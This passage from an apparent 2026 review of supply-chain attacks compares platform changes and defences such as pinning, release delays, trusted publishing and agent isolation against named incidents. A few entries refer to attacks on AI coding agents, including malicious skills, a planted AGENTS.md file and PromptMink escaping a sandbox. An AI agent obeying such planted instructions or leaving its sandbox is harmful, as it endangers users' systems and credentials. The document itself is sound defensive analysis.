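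Approval stops an attack only if the attacker cannot give it. In October, LiteLLM's attacker used stolen tokens to give approval. A registry can prevent this by requiring a fresh login with a physical security key, because a stolen GitHub token cannot complete that login or turn off the requirement.

People also approve things without checking them, as developers do when prompted to trust a project. A maintainer who sees only a version number may notice an unexpected release, but can't see whether an expected one contains malicious code.

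### What the platforms changed in 2026

Several of this year's changes would have hindered particular attacks had they come earlier:

| When | Change | Earlier attack it would have hindered |
|---|---|---|
| May | npm cancels tokens that can publish without two-factor login | Cline |
| June | GitHub blocks common unsafe ways of fetching contributors' code | Trivy, in February |
| June | GitHub makes caches read-only for less trusted triggers | TanStack |
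| June | AWS fixes Amazon Q's automatic running of commands from project settings | None known |
| July | npm 12 blocks install scripts by default | Nx in 2025, axios |
| October | npm refuses publishing requests from comment-triggered workflows | openapi-react-query-codegen |
| November | Cursor announces that it has rebuilt its extension marketplace | The false Claude Code extension |
| December | GitHub disables `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories | Trivy and TanStack |

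GitHub also added a read-only mode for important npm accounts and gave owners tools to revoke exposed credentials themselves. npm now supports trusted publishing from CircleCI. InfoQ observes that GitHub makes only the moderate changes automatically, while maintainers still have to opt in to trusted and staged publishing. On PyPI, most projects that publish through GitHub had not adopted trusted publishing by May.

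### Defences against cases

The table assumes that each defence was set up correctly before the attack. "Limited" means that the attack could still have begun but would have done less damage.

| Defence | Would have stopped or limited | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning to file or commit hashes | LiteLLM (both attacks), axios, Trivy's moved tags | Nx Console, Miasma's settings files |
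| Release delay of three to seven days | LiteLLM's PyPI releases, telnyx, axios, Cline, TanStack | Trivy's moved tags, the Paperclip skills |
| Blocking install scripts | Nx in 2025, Cline, axios, keyv | LiteLLM, Mistral, durabletask, AsyncAPI |
| Trusted publishing, with old tokens cancelled | lightning, Cline, LiteLLM in March | TanStack, Red Hat, LiteLLM in October |
| Provenance checks | Cline, Mistral's Python package | TanStack, LiteLLM in October |
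| Short-lived and narrow credentials | Amazon Q, LiteLLM (both attacks), the spread inside Hugging Face | TanStack |
| Network limits | Theft from build machines by LiteLLM's March malware | Nx's uploads to GitHub, OpenAI's models and Artifactory |
| Isolated machines for agents | The AGENTS.md file in Downloads | PromptMink, once the program left the sandbox |
| Inspection before use | telnyx and Claude's PyPI package, for users who waited for the result | Skills that contain only misleading prose, in tests |
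| Human approval of releases | Nx Console, TanStack | LiteLLM in October |
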